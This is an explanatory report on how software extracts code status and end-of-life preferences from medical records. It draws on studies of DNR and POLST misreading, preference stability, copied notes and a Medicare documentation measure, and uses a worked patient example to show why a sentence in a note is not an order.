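A DNR order suspended for surgery is easy to misread as either still in force or permanently cancelled. Anaesthesia often requires a breathing tube and can cause an arrest that staff can quickly reverse, so a patient and surgical team may agree to pause the order during the operation. The extracted entry needs to include when the pause ends, but someone must still check whether staff have reinstated the order.

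Conditional wishes and partial codes lose their meaning if software keeps only a label. *Partial Codes Risk Whole Confusion* examined 15 partial code orders for 12 patients aged from nine months to 22 years. Nearly all the records had a note about the goals-of-care conversation within a day of the order, but only 53 percent covered every part of the order. Reading the note would therefore not have been enough to reconstruct about half of the orders. Two patients also had a portable form marked "full treatment", despite the limits in their hospital order.

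It also matters who made the decision. *Study: Many POLST Forms Completed by Surrogates* (2019) reports that surrogates signed 253 of 606 Massachusetts forms and were 60 percent less likely than patients to choose "all treatment". Patients who can't decide for themselves may also be sicker, so this doesn't show that surrogates misreported anyone's wishes. But software that attributed every form to the patient would hide the difference.

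### Living wills and the TRIAD studies

A living will is the part of an advance directive that states treatment wishes. It usually takes effect only if the patient can no longer decide and has a terminal or irreversible condition. Ruth could sign one that refuses life support in those circumstances and still want CPR if her heart stopped during a routine operation.

The main evidence that clinicians confuse living wills with DNR orders comes from TRIAD (The Realistic Interpretation of Advance Directives), a series of studies by the Pennsylvania emergency physician Ferdinando Mirarchi and colleagues. In *TRIAD II*, Mirarchi, Kalantzis and colleagues (2009) surveyed 127 emergency medical technicians and paramedics at a training event. After reading a living will, 90 percent concluded that the patient was DNR. Ninety-two percent took DNR to mean comfort or end-of-life care. Someone who makes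 both mistakes will treat a living will, which is about terminal illness, as a request for comfort care today.

The researchers then added the words "full code" to the living will. In one case, this raised the share of respondents who would intubate the patient from 15 to 56 percent. The explicit code status helped, but many respondents would still have withheld treatment.

Physicians also misread living wills as DNR orders. American Medical News (2012) reports that 78 percent did so in *TRIAD III*, which analysed 768 responses from residents and faculty in 34 states.

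Emergency providers also disagreed about how to interpret POLST forms. Relias Media's *ED Physicians Remain Confused about POLST Orders for End-of-Life Care* describes surveys of 223 emergency physicians and 1,069 ambulance staff and other prehospital providers in Pennsylvania. Respondents read cases with different combinations of resuscitation and treatment orders. In most cases, agreement fell well short of the 95 percent that the researchers required for consensus.

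*TRIAD VIII* (2017) randomly assigned 1,366 physicians to receive one of two surveys, and 54 percent responded. Both surveys had nine scenarios with a living will or POLST form, but one also included a video of the patient explaining their wishes. Respondents reached consensus on code status in two scenarios with the documents alone and in four with the video.

These studies are limited because they record what people would do in invented cases, and a 95 percent consensus is a demanding standard. Disagreement about a POLST form is not the same as error, since a form marked "No CPR" is a DNR order. Another group needs to confirm the video result, because Mirarchi owns a company that makes video directives, as Hoffman and Mirarchi (2018) disclose in *Empowering Patients and Agents to Help Prevent Errors with Living Wills*. The misreading of living wills is better supported, since it appeared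 among both physicians and ambulance staff.

Annotators could also introduce this confusion into a reference standard. If two clinicians both label "living will on file" as DNR, their kappa will be perfect, and software trained on their labels will learn the mistake. The codebook should therefore specify that a living will alone does not establish a code status.

### What patients want when somebody asks

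Even a correctly extracted order may not match the patient's wishes. *TRIAD XII* (Mirarchi, Juhasz and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 101 hospital patients who had a DNR or POLST order, or with their healthcare agents when necessary. The order conflicted with the patient's wishes in 44 percent of cases. In a quarter of cases, the patient or agent did not know about the DNR order. Thirty percent of the patients asked for CPR, and 63 percent wanted a trial of aggressive treatment if improvement was likely.

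A patient can want such a trial and still refuse CPR, so the 63 percent does not measure error. The 30 percent is much harder to reconcile with a DNR order. Even software that extracted all 101 orders perfectly from the chart would match what patients and agents told the interviewers only 56 percent of the time.

Doctors rescinded 38 percent of the orders after the interviews. AHRQ PSNet's *TRIAD XII* (2019), a government summary, describes this as more than a third of the patients whose wishes conflicted with their order. But the original abstract puts the conflicting orders that remained in force at 6 percent, so the 38 percent refers to all the patients. Doctors therefore withdrew about six in seven conflicting orders, a much higher share than the summary reports. The study comes from one centre, and because it covered people with DNR or POLST orders, it can't show how often full-code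 patients want less treatment.

Other studies suggest that this happens often. *Discrepant Advanced Directives and Code Status Orders* (2019) cites a Canadian study in which 35 percent of 308 patients who preferred limited care had full-code orders. In a Maryland intensive care unit, where 103 of 122 patients were full code, researchers asked family members and other proxies what each patient would prefer. According to *More than one in three proxies do not know their loved one's current code status*, 54 gave a preference that matched the order, 31 didn't know, and 35 gave a different preference. Of those 35, 32 thought the patient would want less life support. Some of the orders may still have been right, because the proxies could have been mistaken about what the patient wanted.

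### Testing software on code status

Researchers already use text mining to study code status. *Cross-institution text mining to uncover clinical associations* (2023), for example, relates code status to social factors in intensive care. But the accuracy results described earlier mostly measure whether software found a passage about code status, or how closely its summary resembled a nurse's. They don't show how often the software returned "full code" for a patient with a DNR order.

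Even a test of whether a system extracts the right code status can miss difficult cases if the possible answers are too simple. Murin's DNR/DNI field, for example, has only "yes", "no" and "not documented", which can't represent a suspended order or a wish to try a ventilator for three days.

An overall accuracy score can also hide these errors. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 mentions of code status in a test set are plain entries such as "DNR" and the other 50 resemble the six phrases above. Software that gets every plain entry right and every difficult one wrong will be 95 percent accurate. A team should therefore collect real examples of each difficult phrase and report results for each separately.

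Errors that mistake DNR for full code should be counted separately from those that mistake full code for DNR. Hoffman and Mirarchi report that Pennsylvania hospitals and other acute-care facilities recorded nearly 100 events involving code status or treatment level in 2016. Staff had resuscitated 29 patients against their wishes and failed to treat two who wanted treatment, while the rest were near misses. The state's patient safety authority could not verify whether the underlying orders were correct, and reported events do not reliably measure how often mistakes happen. The reports do show that errors in either direction can harm patients.

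### A record that keeps the ambiguity

A safer design creates a separate entry for each statement, with these fields:

- **Value:** the choice for each treatment, such as CPR or a ventilator, with "undecided", "suspended" and "not stated" among the options.
- **Conditions:** any time limit or circumstance, in the words of the source.
- **Who said it:** the patient, a surrogate, a clinician, or nobody if the value is a default.
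- **Source type:** hospital order, POLST form, advance directive or note.
- **Quoted text:** the exact words, or the boxes ticked on a form.
- **Author and date:** who made the entry and when.

The author of a note is often recording what someone else said. A doctor may write down what a daughter remembers her mother saying, and either the daughter's memory or the doctor's record could be wrong.

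Suppose Ruth returns to hospital in June with pneumonia and is too breathless to talk for long. Her record now has three relevant entries.

| Field | Hospital order | POLST form | Progress note |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR | Attempt | Do not attempt | Not stated |
| Ventilator | Not stated separately | Avoid if possible | Accept |
| Conditions | None | None | A few days, if the infection is treatable |
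| Who said it | Nobody, admission default | Ruth | Her daughter, repeating what Ruth told her |
| Quoted text | "Full code (default)" | "No CPR" and "Selective treatments" ticked | "Daughter says Ruth would take the ventilator for a few days if this is treatable" |
| Author and date | Admission software, June | Ward doctor, April | Emergency doctor, June |

A program that used the latest order would return "full code", and staff could then give Ruth CPR she had refused. A program that used the most restrictive entry would return "DNR/DNI" and omit the report that she would now accept a ventilator. A language model asked for one answer might return "partial code", which nobody has ordered.

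With the entries side by side, the doctor can see that the only entry in favour of CPR is a default. The real uncertainty is about the ventilator, and it comes from something Ruth told her daughter. The doctor can ask Ruth whether she would accept a ventilator for a few days, which she could answer with a nod, and confirm that she still refuses CPR.

ACEP recommends a similar approach when a portable form contains contradictory orders. If there is time, the doctor should ask the patient, the clinician who signed the form, or the surrogate. Otherwise the doctor should follow the patient's recorded values or, if there are none, act in the patient's best interests.

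In one of the Pennsylvania reports, nobody had resolved a conflict between a patient's electronic record and POLST form beforehand. The record contained "CPR assess needed", so staff treated the patient as full code and began CPR. A nurse then showed the team a copy of the POLST form, and a doctor telephoned the family, who asked them to stop. By then the patient had had chest compressions and an attempt at placing a central line.

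## Telling whether a recorded preference is still current

Software can correctly extract a patient's recorded preference and still mislead a doctor if the patient has since changed their mind. The size of this problem depends on how often seriously ill people change their goals and whether the record shows when they stated them.

### Goals that changed within a year

*Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients* tracked the recorded goals of 109 people admitted to three University of Pennsylvania hospitals between April and July 2019. A prediction model had given each of them at least a 50 percent chance of dying within six months. Six doctors in training worked in pairs to read the notes from six months before admission to six months after. The two members of each pair independently assigned each goals-of-care discussion to one of four categories.

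The records of 85 patients contained 338 discussions, only 35 percent of which were in advance care planning notes. The starting goal in the table comes from the last discussion before admission or, if there was none, the first one after it.

| Category | Starting goal (85 patients) | All discussions (338) |
|---|---|---|
| Life extension | 37 (44%) | 92 (27%) |
| Maintain or improve function | 28 (33%) | 111 (33%) |
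| Comfort | 3 (4%) | 83 (25%) |
| Unclear | 17 (20%) | 52 (15%) |

The two readers agreed on 75 percent of the discussions (kappa 0.67). Agreement was highest for comfort, at 90 percent, and lowest for unclear goals, at 68 percent.

For 66 patients, the goal in a later discussion was in a different category from the starting goal, and 49 of them changed to comfort. The paper reports the 66 as 86 percent, which is their share of the 77 patients who had more than one discussion. If a system stored the starting goal for all 85 patients, a later discussion would contradict it for 78 percent of them.

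The stored goal was contradicted at some point for 78 percent of the 85 patients, but some of them may have gone back to it. The figures for patients who died give a lower limit. Forty-two of them had a comfort goal before death, but only three of the 85 had started with one, so at least 39 must have ended with a different goal. The stored goal would therefore be wrong by the end of the record for between 46 and 78 percent of the 85. Among the 49 people who died with a discussion on record, it would be wrong for at least 80 percent.

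Not all of these changes were reversals, since 16 of the 17 patients who started with an unclear goal later had a clear one. The 66 presumably include those 16, in which case 50 of the 68 patients who started with a clear goal (74 percent) had a later discussion in a different category.

Labelling errors can also look like changes of mind. Two readers who each chose the right category 86 percent of the time would agree on about 75 percent of discussions. If a patient with four discussions never changed goals, one of these readers would label all four correctly only about 55 percent of the time. The published labels should be more accurate than this, because physicians with expertise in critical care and palliative care settled the disagreements. Random errors also wouldn't explain why most changes were towards comfort, the category on which readers agreed most.

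The rate of change probably doesn't apply to most hospital patients. The researchers chose people who were likely to die soon, and they suggest that clinicians tend to reopen the subject when a disease progresses or a complication occurs. Patients who died had a median of four discussions, compared with one for survivors. Metastatic cancer was the only patient characteristic associated with a change, but the size of the association is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. The paper gives rates of change of 100 percent with metastatic cancer and 34 percent without. With 50 metastatic cancer patients in the study, those rates are inconsistent with the 66 changes reported among 77 people.

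Among patients who died, half of the last recorded goals-of-care discussions took place within 2.6 days of death. A doctor who checked one of those patients' records a week before death would have found an older goal, or none.

### Why some goals were unclear

The researchers reread the 52 discussions with unclear goals, along with 58 on which the readers had truly disagreed. Thin documentation was the most common problem in the unclear discussions (23 of 52). One note recorded that a patient had left hospice and did not want to go back, but not what the patient wanted instead.

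Other patients had two goals at once, or a goal that depended on how their illness progressed. One felt very unwell on dialysis and was refusing it for that day only, but wanted to live. Goals like these caused 31 of the 58 disagreements between readers. In a third group, the patient or family had not decided, and some had asked for a day or two to think.

These reasons call for different follow-up. If a family has asked for two days, someone needs to check the entry in two days. A conditional goal may remain valid for months, until the condition is met. A vague note won't become clearer with time, so someone has to ask its author or the patient. A system that stores only "unclear" loses the information a doctor needs to tell these cases apart.

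### Whether care matched the latest goal

Auriemma, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes*, studied whether the same 109 patients received treatment that fitted their goals. They divided the six months after admission into periods, starting a new one at each goals-of-care discussion, and removed the notes that contained those discussions. Reviewers who did not know the patient's goal then used the same four categories to judge what the care in each period was meant to achieve.

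Care matched the goal in 198 of the 398 periods (50 percent) and did not match in 74 (19 percent). In the other 126 (32 percent), the researchers couldn't tell, most often because no discussion from before admission was on record (60 periods). The goal was unclear in 52 periods, and the purpose of the care was unclear in 16.

The results depended heavily on when the researchers looked. Of the 50 patients who died, 42 (84 percent) were receiving care that matched their goal at the time of death. Over the full six months, only eight of the 109 patients had matching care in every period.

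The reviewers agreed almost perfectly in their judgements of the care (kappa 0.92), but the comparison also relied on the goal labels, which had a kappa of 0.67. The matches are therefore less certain than 0.92 suggests.

Mismatches were most common when the goal was to maintain or improve function, occurring in 35 percent of periods, compared with 19 percent for life extension and 22 percent for comfort. The method may have produced some of these mismatches. Care that keeps a person alive often helps them function too, but reviewers had to choose one category. When they couldn't decide between the two, they could treat full code as a sign of life extension and DNR or DNI as a sign of function. Full code is often only a default, so this rule could make care look mismatched even when nobody had chosen full code.

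The name of a treatment also did not reliably indicate its purpose. Doctors drained abdominal fluid from some patients to relieve pain, which suited a comfort goal, and from others to find the cause of shock. Software that compared a list of procedures with a list of goals would miss this difference.

The median period lasted seven days, which Auriemma and colleagues take as a sign that most comparisons used current goals. Although that is true of the typical period, longer periods contain more days, so the recorded goals may be out of date on a typical day. If a patient had five discussions during one week in hospital and none for the next five months, most of her periods would be short, but nearly all of her days would fall in the last one.

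The study took place in one health system, and nobody asked the patients or their doctors whether the classifications were right. The researchers recommend asking them in future work, and also want categories that allow for several goals at once.

### How stable preferences are in other studies

Reviews seem to disagree about how often patients' end-of-life preferences change. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 articles with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70 percent of patients' preferences stayed the same. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of them at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference.

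Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the reviews counted changes. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any time, and used the highest figure when a study reported several. Patients who are interviewed more often have more chances to give a different answer. If the chance of a change between one interview and the next is 15 percent, then 15 percent of patients will have changed after one repeat interview, and about 62 percent will have changed at least once after six, even though their preferences are equally stable between interviews.

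The review's data fit this explanation. Among its 15 better-quality studies, each additional assessment was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients whose preferences changed. The length of follow-up made no clear difference. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because it includes so few studies. The review's 25 studies include the Pennsylvania goal study, so the review does not independently confirm it.

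A doctor reading a record needs to know how likely it is that a preference entered in March still holds in June. Counting everyone who ever changed a preference overstates the risk that the entry is out of date, because some people change back. A figure averaged over many preferences can hide a change in the one that matters today.

Some preferences seem to last longer than others. In the 2014 review, preferences to forgo a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive one. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and found that broader goals also differed in stability. Being comfortable was the most stable goal, with 86 percent of participants rating its importance consistently, compared with 61 percent for extending life. The share who considered longer life important fell from 43 percent at the start to 32 percent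 at 12 weeks, then rose to 39 percent. A single interview at 12 weeks could therefore have recorded a temporary drop in how much some people valued longer life.

An old refusal still isn't safe to rely on. One small study in the review by Murali and colleagues found that patients who initially preferred less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals.

The strongest evidence that preferences stay stable comes from *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), a six-year questionnaire study of people in the Netherlands with an advance directive. In each questionnaire, about 97 to 98 percent of those who had been through a major event, such as an illness or a bereavement, said their preferences were unchanged or stronger.

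These respondents differed from Ruth. Researchers had recruited them through two associations with firm and opposing views on the end of life, and 96 percent lived in their own homes. The researchers also asked people whether an event had changed their views, instead of asking for their preferences twice and comparing the answers, and someone whose views have changed gradually may not notice.

The Dutch study also shows how a doctor's copy of a directive can go out of date. Among members of one association who had experienced a major event, 6 to 10 percent altered their directive or wrote a new one in each 18-month period. Over the same periods, only 14 to 22 percent of all the association's members with a directive discussed it with their general practitioner. Some of the changes may have been minor, since far fewer people said their preferences had changed.

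### Which events come before a change

Murali and colleagues found that changes in patients' preferences were linked to health, mood and understanding of the illness. In one study, cancer patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, heart failure patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment. Depression, hopelessness and distress were each associated with change in one study. Age and sex were not associated with change in any study that tested them.

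However, nine of the 24 articles in the 2014 review examined changes in health, and together they showed no consistent relationship with changes in preference. The reviews also differ on advance care planning. The earlier one found that people who had done it had more stable preferences, while the later one found no clear effect.

There is also no established interval for asking again. Robinson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 studies of older people's preferences. The evidence does not define how often to review planning documents or which patients to put first, according to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a summary from HPCO, Ontario's hospice and palliative care association. So a hospital that labels every entry "expired" after six months is making an administrative choice. It makes more sense to show each entry's age and the major events since it was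 recorded, and to treat those events as reasons to ask again.

### How a record hides the age of a statement

To show how old a statement is, software needs the date the patient made it. The record system reliably stores when someone saved a note, but that can be months after the conversation.

Copy-forward, reusing text from an earlier note in a new one, can make an old preference look current. Suppose Ruth's oncologist recorded her wish about a breathing machine in March, and a ward doctor copies that sentence into an admission note dated June. If the next five daily notes copy it too, the record has seven statements of a wish that Ruth expressed once. A program that relies on the latest mention would classify the wish as current, and one that counts mentions would rate it as well supported.

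Two studies give an indirect idea of how much notes can repeat the same discussion. In the Washington pilot, patients with a discussion had an average of ten positive notes each, mostly from a single hospital stay. The 85 Pennsylvania patients had an average of four discussions each over as much as a year. The studies used different definitions, and Washington's count includes fresh summaries as well as copied text, but many of those ten notes must describe the same conversations.

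A hospital can measure copying in its own records. For a sample of patients, a program takes each passage about goals of care and searches that patient's earlier notes for the same run of words. The share of passages with a match is the copying rate. The program should leave out sentences that appear in many patients' notes, because those usually come from a template.

Even newly written text can describe an old conversation. A note from June might read, "In clinic this spring she told us she wanted to be at home." Relative dates become wrong when someone copies them into a later note. If a clinician copies "Yesterday she said she would accept dialysis" into the next day's note, the conversation appears to have happened a day later than it did, and each new copy moves the apparent date forward again.

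Scanned forms have several dates, and software may find only the scan date, which is the least useful. It shows when the form reached the hospital, but a patient could have signed an advance directive two years before anyone uploaded it. If the handwritten date is illegible, the scan date still gives the latest day the patient could have signed, and the edition date printed on a standard form gives the earliest.

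### Dating and ordering the entries

The following procedure starts from the separate entries described under code status, each with its quotation, source and author.

1. Find the conversation date. If the text gives one, store it separately from the note's date. If it says "yesterday", count back from the earliest note that contains the sentence. If it gives no date, store "on or before" the date of that earliest note. An honest range is better than a false exact date.
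2. Group the duplicates. Keep the earliest version as the source and list the later copies beneath it. If a later note adds "reviewed with Ruth today, unchanged", record a new conversation, because she has confirmed the wish.
3. Put the entries in order by conversation date, with a separate sequence for each subject. A statement about dialysis doesn't update one about CPR. If two date ranges overlap, mark the order as unknown.
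4. Mark how each entry relates to earlier ones on the same subject. It may replace an earlier entry, repeat it, add a condition to it or conflict with it. Mark a replacement only when somebody entitled to decide has made a new decision, and keep the old entry visible.
5. Check for major events since the latest conversation, and flag the entry if there are any. A new conversation that covers the subject clears the flag.

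Grouping duplicates is harder than it sounds because people edit what they copy. A common measure of overlap between two texts is Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of three-word sequences in each text, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a doctor copies a 200-word paragraph and deletes the word "not" from "does not want a breathing machine". The original has 198 three-word sequences and the edited version has 197. They share 195, and 200 appear in one or the other, so the similarity is 0.975. A program that merged everything above 0.9 would hide the most important edit in the paragraph. It should group the two versions but show the words that differ, and a person should check any change to a treatment, a negation or a condition.

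Most of the events in step 5 leave a dated trace outside the free text.

| Later event | Where software might find it | Why it is worth asking again |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, or spread of a known disease | Problem list, pathology or scan report | The patient may now see the prognosis differently |
| Unplanned admission or intensive care | Admission and transfer records | The patient has new experience of the treatment |
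| Surgery | Operating theatre records | Staff may have paused an order and not reinstated it |
| Loss or return of capacity | Capacity assessments, progress notes | A different person may now have to decide |
| End of an agreed trial of treatment | The entry itself | The condition in the entry has run out |

These flags will be common among very ill people. In *Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients*, 54 of the 93 patients who left hospital alive were readmitted within six months, so a rule based on readmission alone would have flagged up to 58 percent of those 93. That rate may be reasonable for people this close to the end of life, but applying the same rule across a whole hospital could produce more flags than staff can follow up.

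The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a preference is still current. The Pennsylvania researchers could not see goals documented by clinicians outside their health system, and an event-based rule can likewise miss events recorded elsewhere. If Ruth had surgery at another hospital, her own hospital's software might not flag her old entry.

### When the newest entry is the wrong one

This is how Ruth's record might look on the second day of her June admission, in the order in which staff made the entries.

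| Date of entry | Content | Date of conversation | Relation to earlier entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Oncologist's note: no breathing machine | March | Original statement |
| April | Hospital order: DNR and DNI | April | Confirms March; applied to that admission |
| April | POLST form: no CPR, selective treatments | April | Agrees with the order on CPR |
| June, first day | Hospital order: full code | None | Admission default; replaces no decision |
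| June, first day | Emergency doctor's note: daughter says Ruth would accept a ventilator for a few days | May | May add an exception to the refusal |
| June, second day | Ward note: no breathing machine | March | Copied from the oncologist's note |

The latest note repeats Ruth's refusal from March, so a rule that takes the latest note would miss what she told her daughter in May. A rule that takes the latest order would return the default. Sorting by conversation date identifies the May statement as the most recent, and the doctor should see that statement first. But it is a second-hand report, so it shouldn't silently replace what Ruth said herself.

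A later statement can also fail to replace an earlier one because of who made it or because the patient was confused at the time. If Ruth's brother tells a nurse that she would want everything done, his remark belongs in the record, but it doesn't replace her recorded preference, because Ruth named her daughter as her surrogate. If Ruth is confused by an infection and shouts that she wants no more needles, staff should take her distress seriously without assuming that she has withdrawn her consent to antibiotics. People write advance directives so that an earlier, considered decision can guide care after they lose capacity. The law on when a later remark revokes a directive varies between places, so a program shouldn't use dates to decide which statement applies.

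Some new entries record temporary changes, such as a pause in a DNR order for an operation. Others record proposals, such as a consultant's suggestion that the team "consider hospice". Software that sorted entries by date without checking whether anyone had made a decision would treat that suggestion as the patient's new goal.

### Testing whether software finds the current preference

A high score for finding or summarising single notes is weak evidence that a model can tell whether a recorded preference is still current. For example, Ekbote and colleagues used one note per patient, so the model never had to choose between an old statement and a newer one.

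A suitable test needs whole records from patients who had several goals-of-care conversations. The team picks a date, hides everything written after it, and uses the software to identify which preference the record supports on that day, who stated it and when. Human readers do the same without seeing the software's output. Repeating this for several dates per patient tests whether the software updates its answer when it should and keeps it when a note only repeats old text.

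As with code status, good results on easy cases can hide failures on hard ones. A program that always returned the first recorded goal would do well on patients who never changed theirs, but would have been wrong about the final goal for at least 46 percent of the Pennsylvania patients with a recorded discussion. A team should report results separately for patients whose recorded preference changed, and compare the software with two simple rules, always taking the first entry and always taking the newest note.

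An evaluation should count different types of error separately. Software can identify the preference correctly but get its date wrong, making a March statement look like a June one. It can also miss a newer preference and return an outdated one, or mistake a default order for a new decision. A team that tests on de-identified notes should first check that the dates are intact, because privacy rules often require researchers to remove or shift them.

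The Pennsylvania goal study could help build such a test, since its readers labelled 338 discussions in sequence. The researchers offer de-identified data to others whose proposals are approved. Another team would still have to label the conversation dates, the copied passages and the preferences that replaced earlier ones.

Even then, the test would measure only what the record supported on the chosen date, which may not be what the patient wanted by then.

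## Deciding whether to act, show or ask

An extracted passage can be accurate and still out of date, so a hospital has to decide in advance how its software may use it. The software could add the passage to a count, show it to a doctor, prompt a conversation or change an order. A mistake that barely affects a count could lead to a patient's death if it changes an order.

### Counting documents for Medicare

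Hospitals in the United States will soon have a new reason to count how many of their patients have their wishes on record. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, which insures Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. CMS (2026) included a measure of this count in a proposed rule of 10 April 2026. It adopted the measure on 31 July, according to its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

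The final Medicare rule lets most hospitals choose which electronic measures to report, with this one available from 2028, according to a summary by the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA, 2026). That is looser than the proposal, which KPBS's *New Medicare rule could make end-of-life care conversations more common, doctors say* describes as requiring hospitals to report. Hospitals that don't meet the program's reporting requirements lose a quarter of their annual payment increase, but their scores don't affect the payment. Eleven specialist cancer hospitals can choose whether to report the measure for 2028 and must report it from 2029.

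The measure's official specification counts an adult patient if the record contains any one of these:

- a planning document, such as an advance directive, the appointment of a surrogate or a POLST form, even if it dates from before the reporting year
- a DNR order coded during a hospital stay that year
- a discussion during a hospital stay that year that led to a recorded decision.

Ruth's directive from two years ago would alone be enough for her hospital to get full credit for her June admission, even though she had refused CPR and the hospital's admission software had entered "full code".

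The measure relies on codes, so a conversation that a doctor records only in a progress note doesn't count until somebody codes it. A hospital could use NLP to find those notes. Moderate accuracy would be enough if staff confirmed each passage it found before coding it.

Many clinicians worry that hospitals will collect paperwork instead of talking with patients. Ian Neel, a geriatrician at UC San Diego Health, told KPBS that he was cautiously optimistic but hoped the measure would not become "another box to check". In *SHM Submits Comments on Medicare Program; Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment Systems* (2026), the Society of Hospital Medicine objects that the measure ignores the quality of conversations, and predicts that staff will copy the same documentation repeatedly through the record. Such copying would make it harder to tell how old a statement is. Aging with Dignity (2026),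 which distributes a widely used advance directive, warned that patients might feel obliged to make a decision.

A hospital could also score fairly well without holding any conversations. KPBS reports that about one in three US adults have documented their wishes. If the same were true of a hospital's patients, it could score about 33 percent by collecting copies of existing documents.

Several commenters asked CMS to count only documentation that staff created or revised during the current admission. CMS declined because earlier planning may still apply, and said each hospital should have a process for reviewing it with the patient. That is reasonable, but the score won't show whether anyone did the review. CMS also said a conversation can count when the patient doesn't want to decide anything, although the April specification calls for a discussion "resulting in a decision".

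The measure does address a gap. Medicare began paying clinicians for advance care planning in 2016, but according to HFMA they billed for fewer than 6 percent of patients in traditional Medicare over the next three years. A hospital with a low score would at least know that it has few patients' wishes on file.

### Missed refusals and invented ones

If software misses a patient's refusal of CPR, staff may resuscitate someone who didn't want it. In *Concordance of End-of-Life Care With End-of-Life Wishes*, a study of people who had died in one health system, few received unwanted life-sustaining treatment. But among those who received CPR, 28 (37.9 percent) had not wanted it. The figures were similar for mechanical ventilation (44, or 42.7 percent) and artificial feeding (20, or 39.1 percent). The study leaves out anyone who survived CPR, including those who were glad of it afterwards.

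Better searching would prevent only some of these cases. *Unwanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation against patients’ “Do Not Attempt Resuscitation” orders* (Kuroda, Ito and Uemura, 2024) reviewed why people in Japan receive CPR outside hospital despite such orders. The causes included missing documentation and discussions that left out the patient. Orders also lacked a standard form and a basis in law, and finding a preference in a note doesn't make it legally binding.

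Staff can end up withholding CPR from a patient who wants it if the software reports a refusal the patient never made or misses the withdrawal of a real one. Staff can stop CPR when somebody shows them a valid refusal, as they did in the Pennsylvania case, but they can't reverse a death. Unwanted CPR is still a serious harm, since it can break ribs or leave a patient alive in a condition she had hoped to avoid.

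How much harm each error does depends on what the software does next.

| What the software does | If it misses a refusal | If it invents a refusal or misses a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the code status | Staff may give unwanted CPR | Staff may withhold CPR from someone who wants it |
| Shows the passage and its source | The doctor may think the patient has no recorded wishes | The doctor can read the passage and dismiss it |
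| Prompts a conversation | Nobody gets a reminder to ask | The patient hears a question she didn't need |

The University of California, San Francisco, has proposed using AI to gather planning notes in one part of the record. It argues that false positives are preferable to false negatives because clinicians can screen false positives quickly. That is true when software only shows a passage, but the same preference would be dangerous in software that changes orders.

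### Why a sentence is not an order

An order means that an authorised clinician has made or confirmed a decision and expects staff to follow it, whereas a sentence in a note shows only what somebody wrote on a particular day.

In an example from UCSF's proposal, the extracted passage records a preference for DNR/DNI and adds that someone "is yet to fill a POLST form but will do so soon". If the patient went home without the form and his heart stopped, an ambulance crew would have no portable order to follow. The names are masked, so it is hard to tell whose preference this is, but the wording suggests that a conservator (a court-appointed decision-maker) was speaking for him.

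Without a valid order, emergency staff generally start CPR, then look for a form or telephone a doctor while they work. The details depend on local law. The systematic review *Non-medical factors in prehospital resuscitation decision-making* includes a survey in which 41.4 percent of respondents felt conflicted when a family asked them not to resuscitate but there was no order. In another survey, 76.6 percent of paramedics said they had no legal latitude to withhold resuscitation from a dying, terminally ill patient, and only 9.8 percent thought they were competent to handle advance directives.

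In a third survey, 63 percent of respondents would have disregarded even an order and started CPR. A sentence retrieved from the notes would probably influence any of these crews less than an order would. Software that gives ambulance staff access to a patient's wishes should show the portable order first and make clear that the notes are only background.

### One record in three situations

A workable rule is to act only on a valid order, show other relevant statements with their sources, and ask whenever the patient or surrogate can answer in time. Software should never create, change or cancel an order by itself.

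Suppose Ruth recovered in June but arrives in the emergency department in October with pneumonia again. Nobody has entered a hospital order for this visit. The software has gathered five entries.

| Date | Entry | Who said it | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | Advance directive naming her daughter as surrogate | Ruth | Ruth |
| 9 April | POLST form: "No CPR" and "Selective treatments" ticked | Ruth | Ward doctor |
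| 12 June | "Nodded yes to ventilator for up to five days for this pneumonia. Still refuses CPR." | Ruth | Ward doctor |
| 3 September | "Not so sure about no CPR now. Wants to talk it over with her oncologist." | Ruth | Clinic nurse |
| 1 October | "Patient is DNR/DNI and declines ventilation." | Nobody | AI-written visit summary |

The newest entry is the least useful. It repeats an order that applied only to the April admission, and it leaves out both the exception Ruth made in June and her doubts in September.

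If Ruth can speak, the software should prompt a conversation and show the September note first. The doctor can mention what Ruth told the nurse and ask whether she has decided about CPR. Her June answer covered only that bout of pneumonia, so the doctor should also ask whether she would accept a ventilator for a few days this time. The doctor then enters a hospital order and, if Ruth has changed her mind about CPR, replaces the POLST form. If her heart stops before she answers, the existing form applies.

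If Ruth is too confused to answer but her daughter can come to the phone, the software should show the directive, the daughter's number and the quotations from June and September. The doctor can read the quotations aloud and ask what Ruth would choose, which may differ from what her daughter wants. Her daughter may know whether Ruth ever spoke to the oncologist. If her daughter doesn't know, the form still applies, because Ruth had expressed doubts without making a new decision. What Ruth accepted in June also gives her daughter good grounds for agreeing to a few days on a ventilator.

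If Ruth's heart stops before anyone can reach her daughter, staff should rely on the POLST form and not attempt CPR. Some doctors would be uneasy about this because of the September note. If the nurse had recorded a clear withdrawal, such as "Ruth wants CPR and asked us to cancel her form", it would be safer to start CPR while somebody checked. Staff can treat a note as a reason to doubt a refusal of CPR, but they shouldn't treat a note as a refusal in itself. The hospital should settle its policy on such notes beforehand, in line with local law.

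If Ruth's breathing fails while her heart is still beating, the form helps less, because no current order, including the form, rules out a ventilator outright. The June note is the best evidence of what she would accept, so the software should show that line immediately. The doctor could reasonably start the ventilator, plan to review it within five days, and keep trying to reach her daughter. A doctor who relied on the AI summary might instead let Ruth die of an infection she would have wanted treated.

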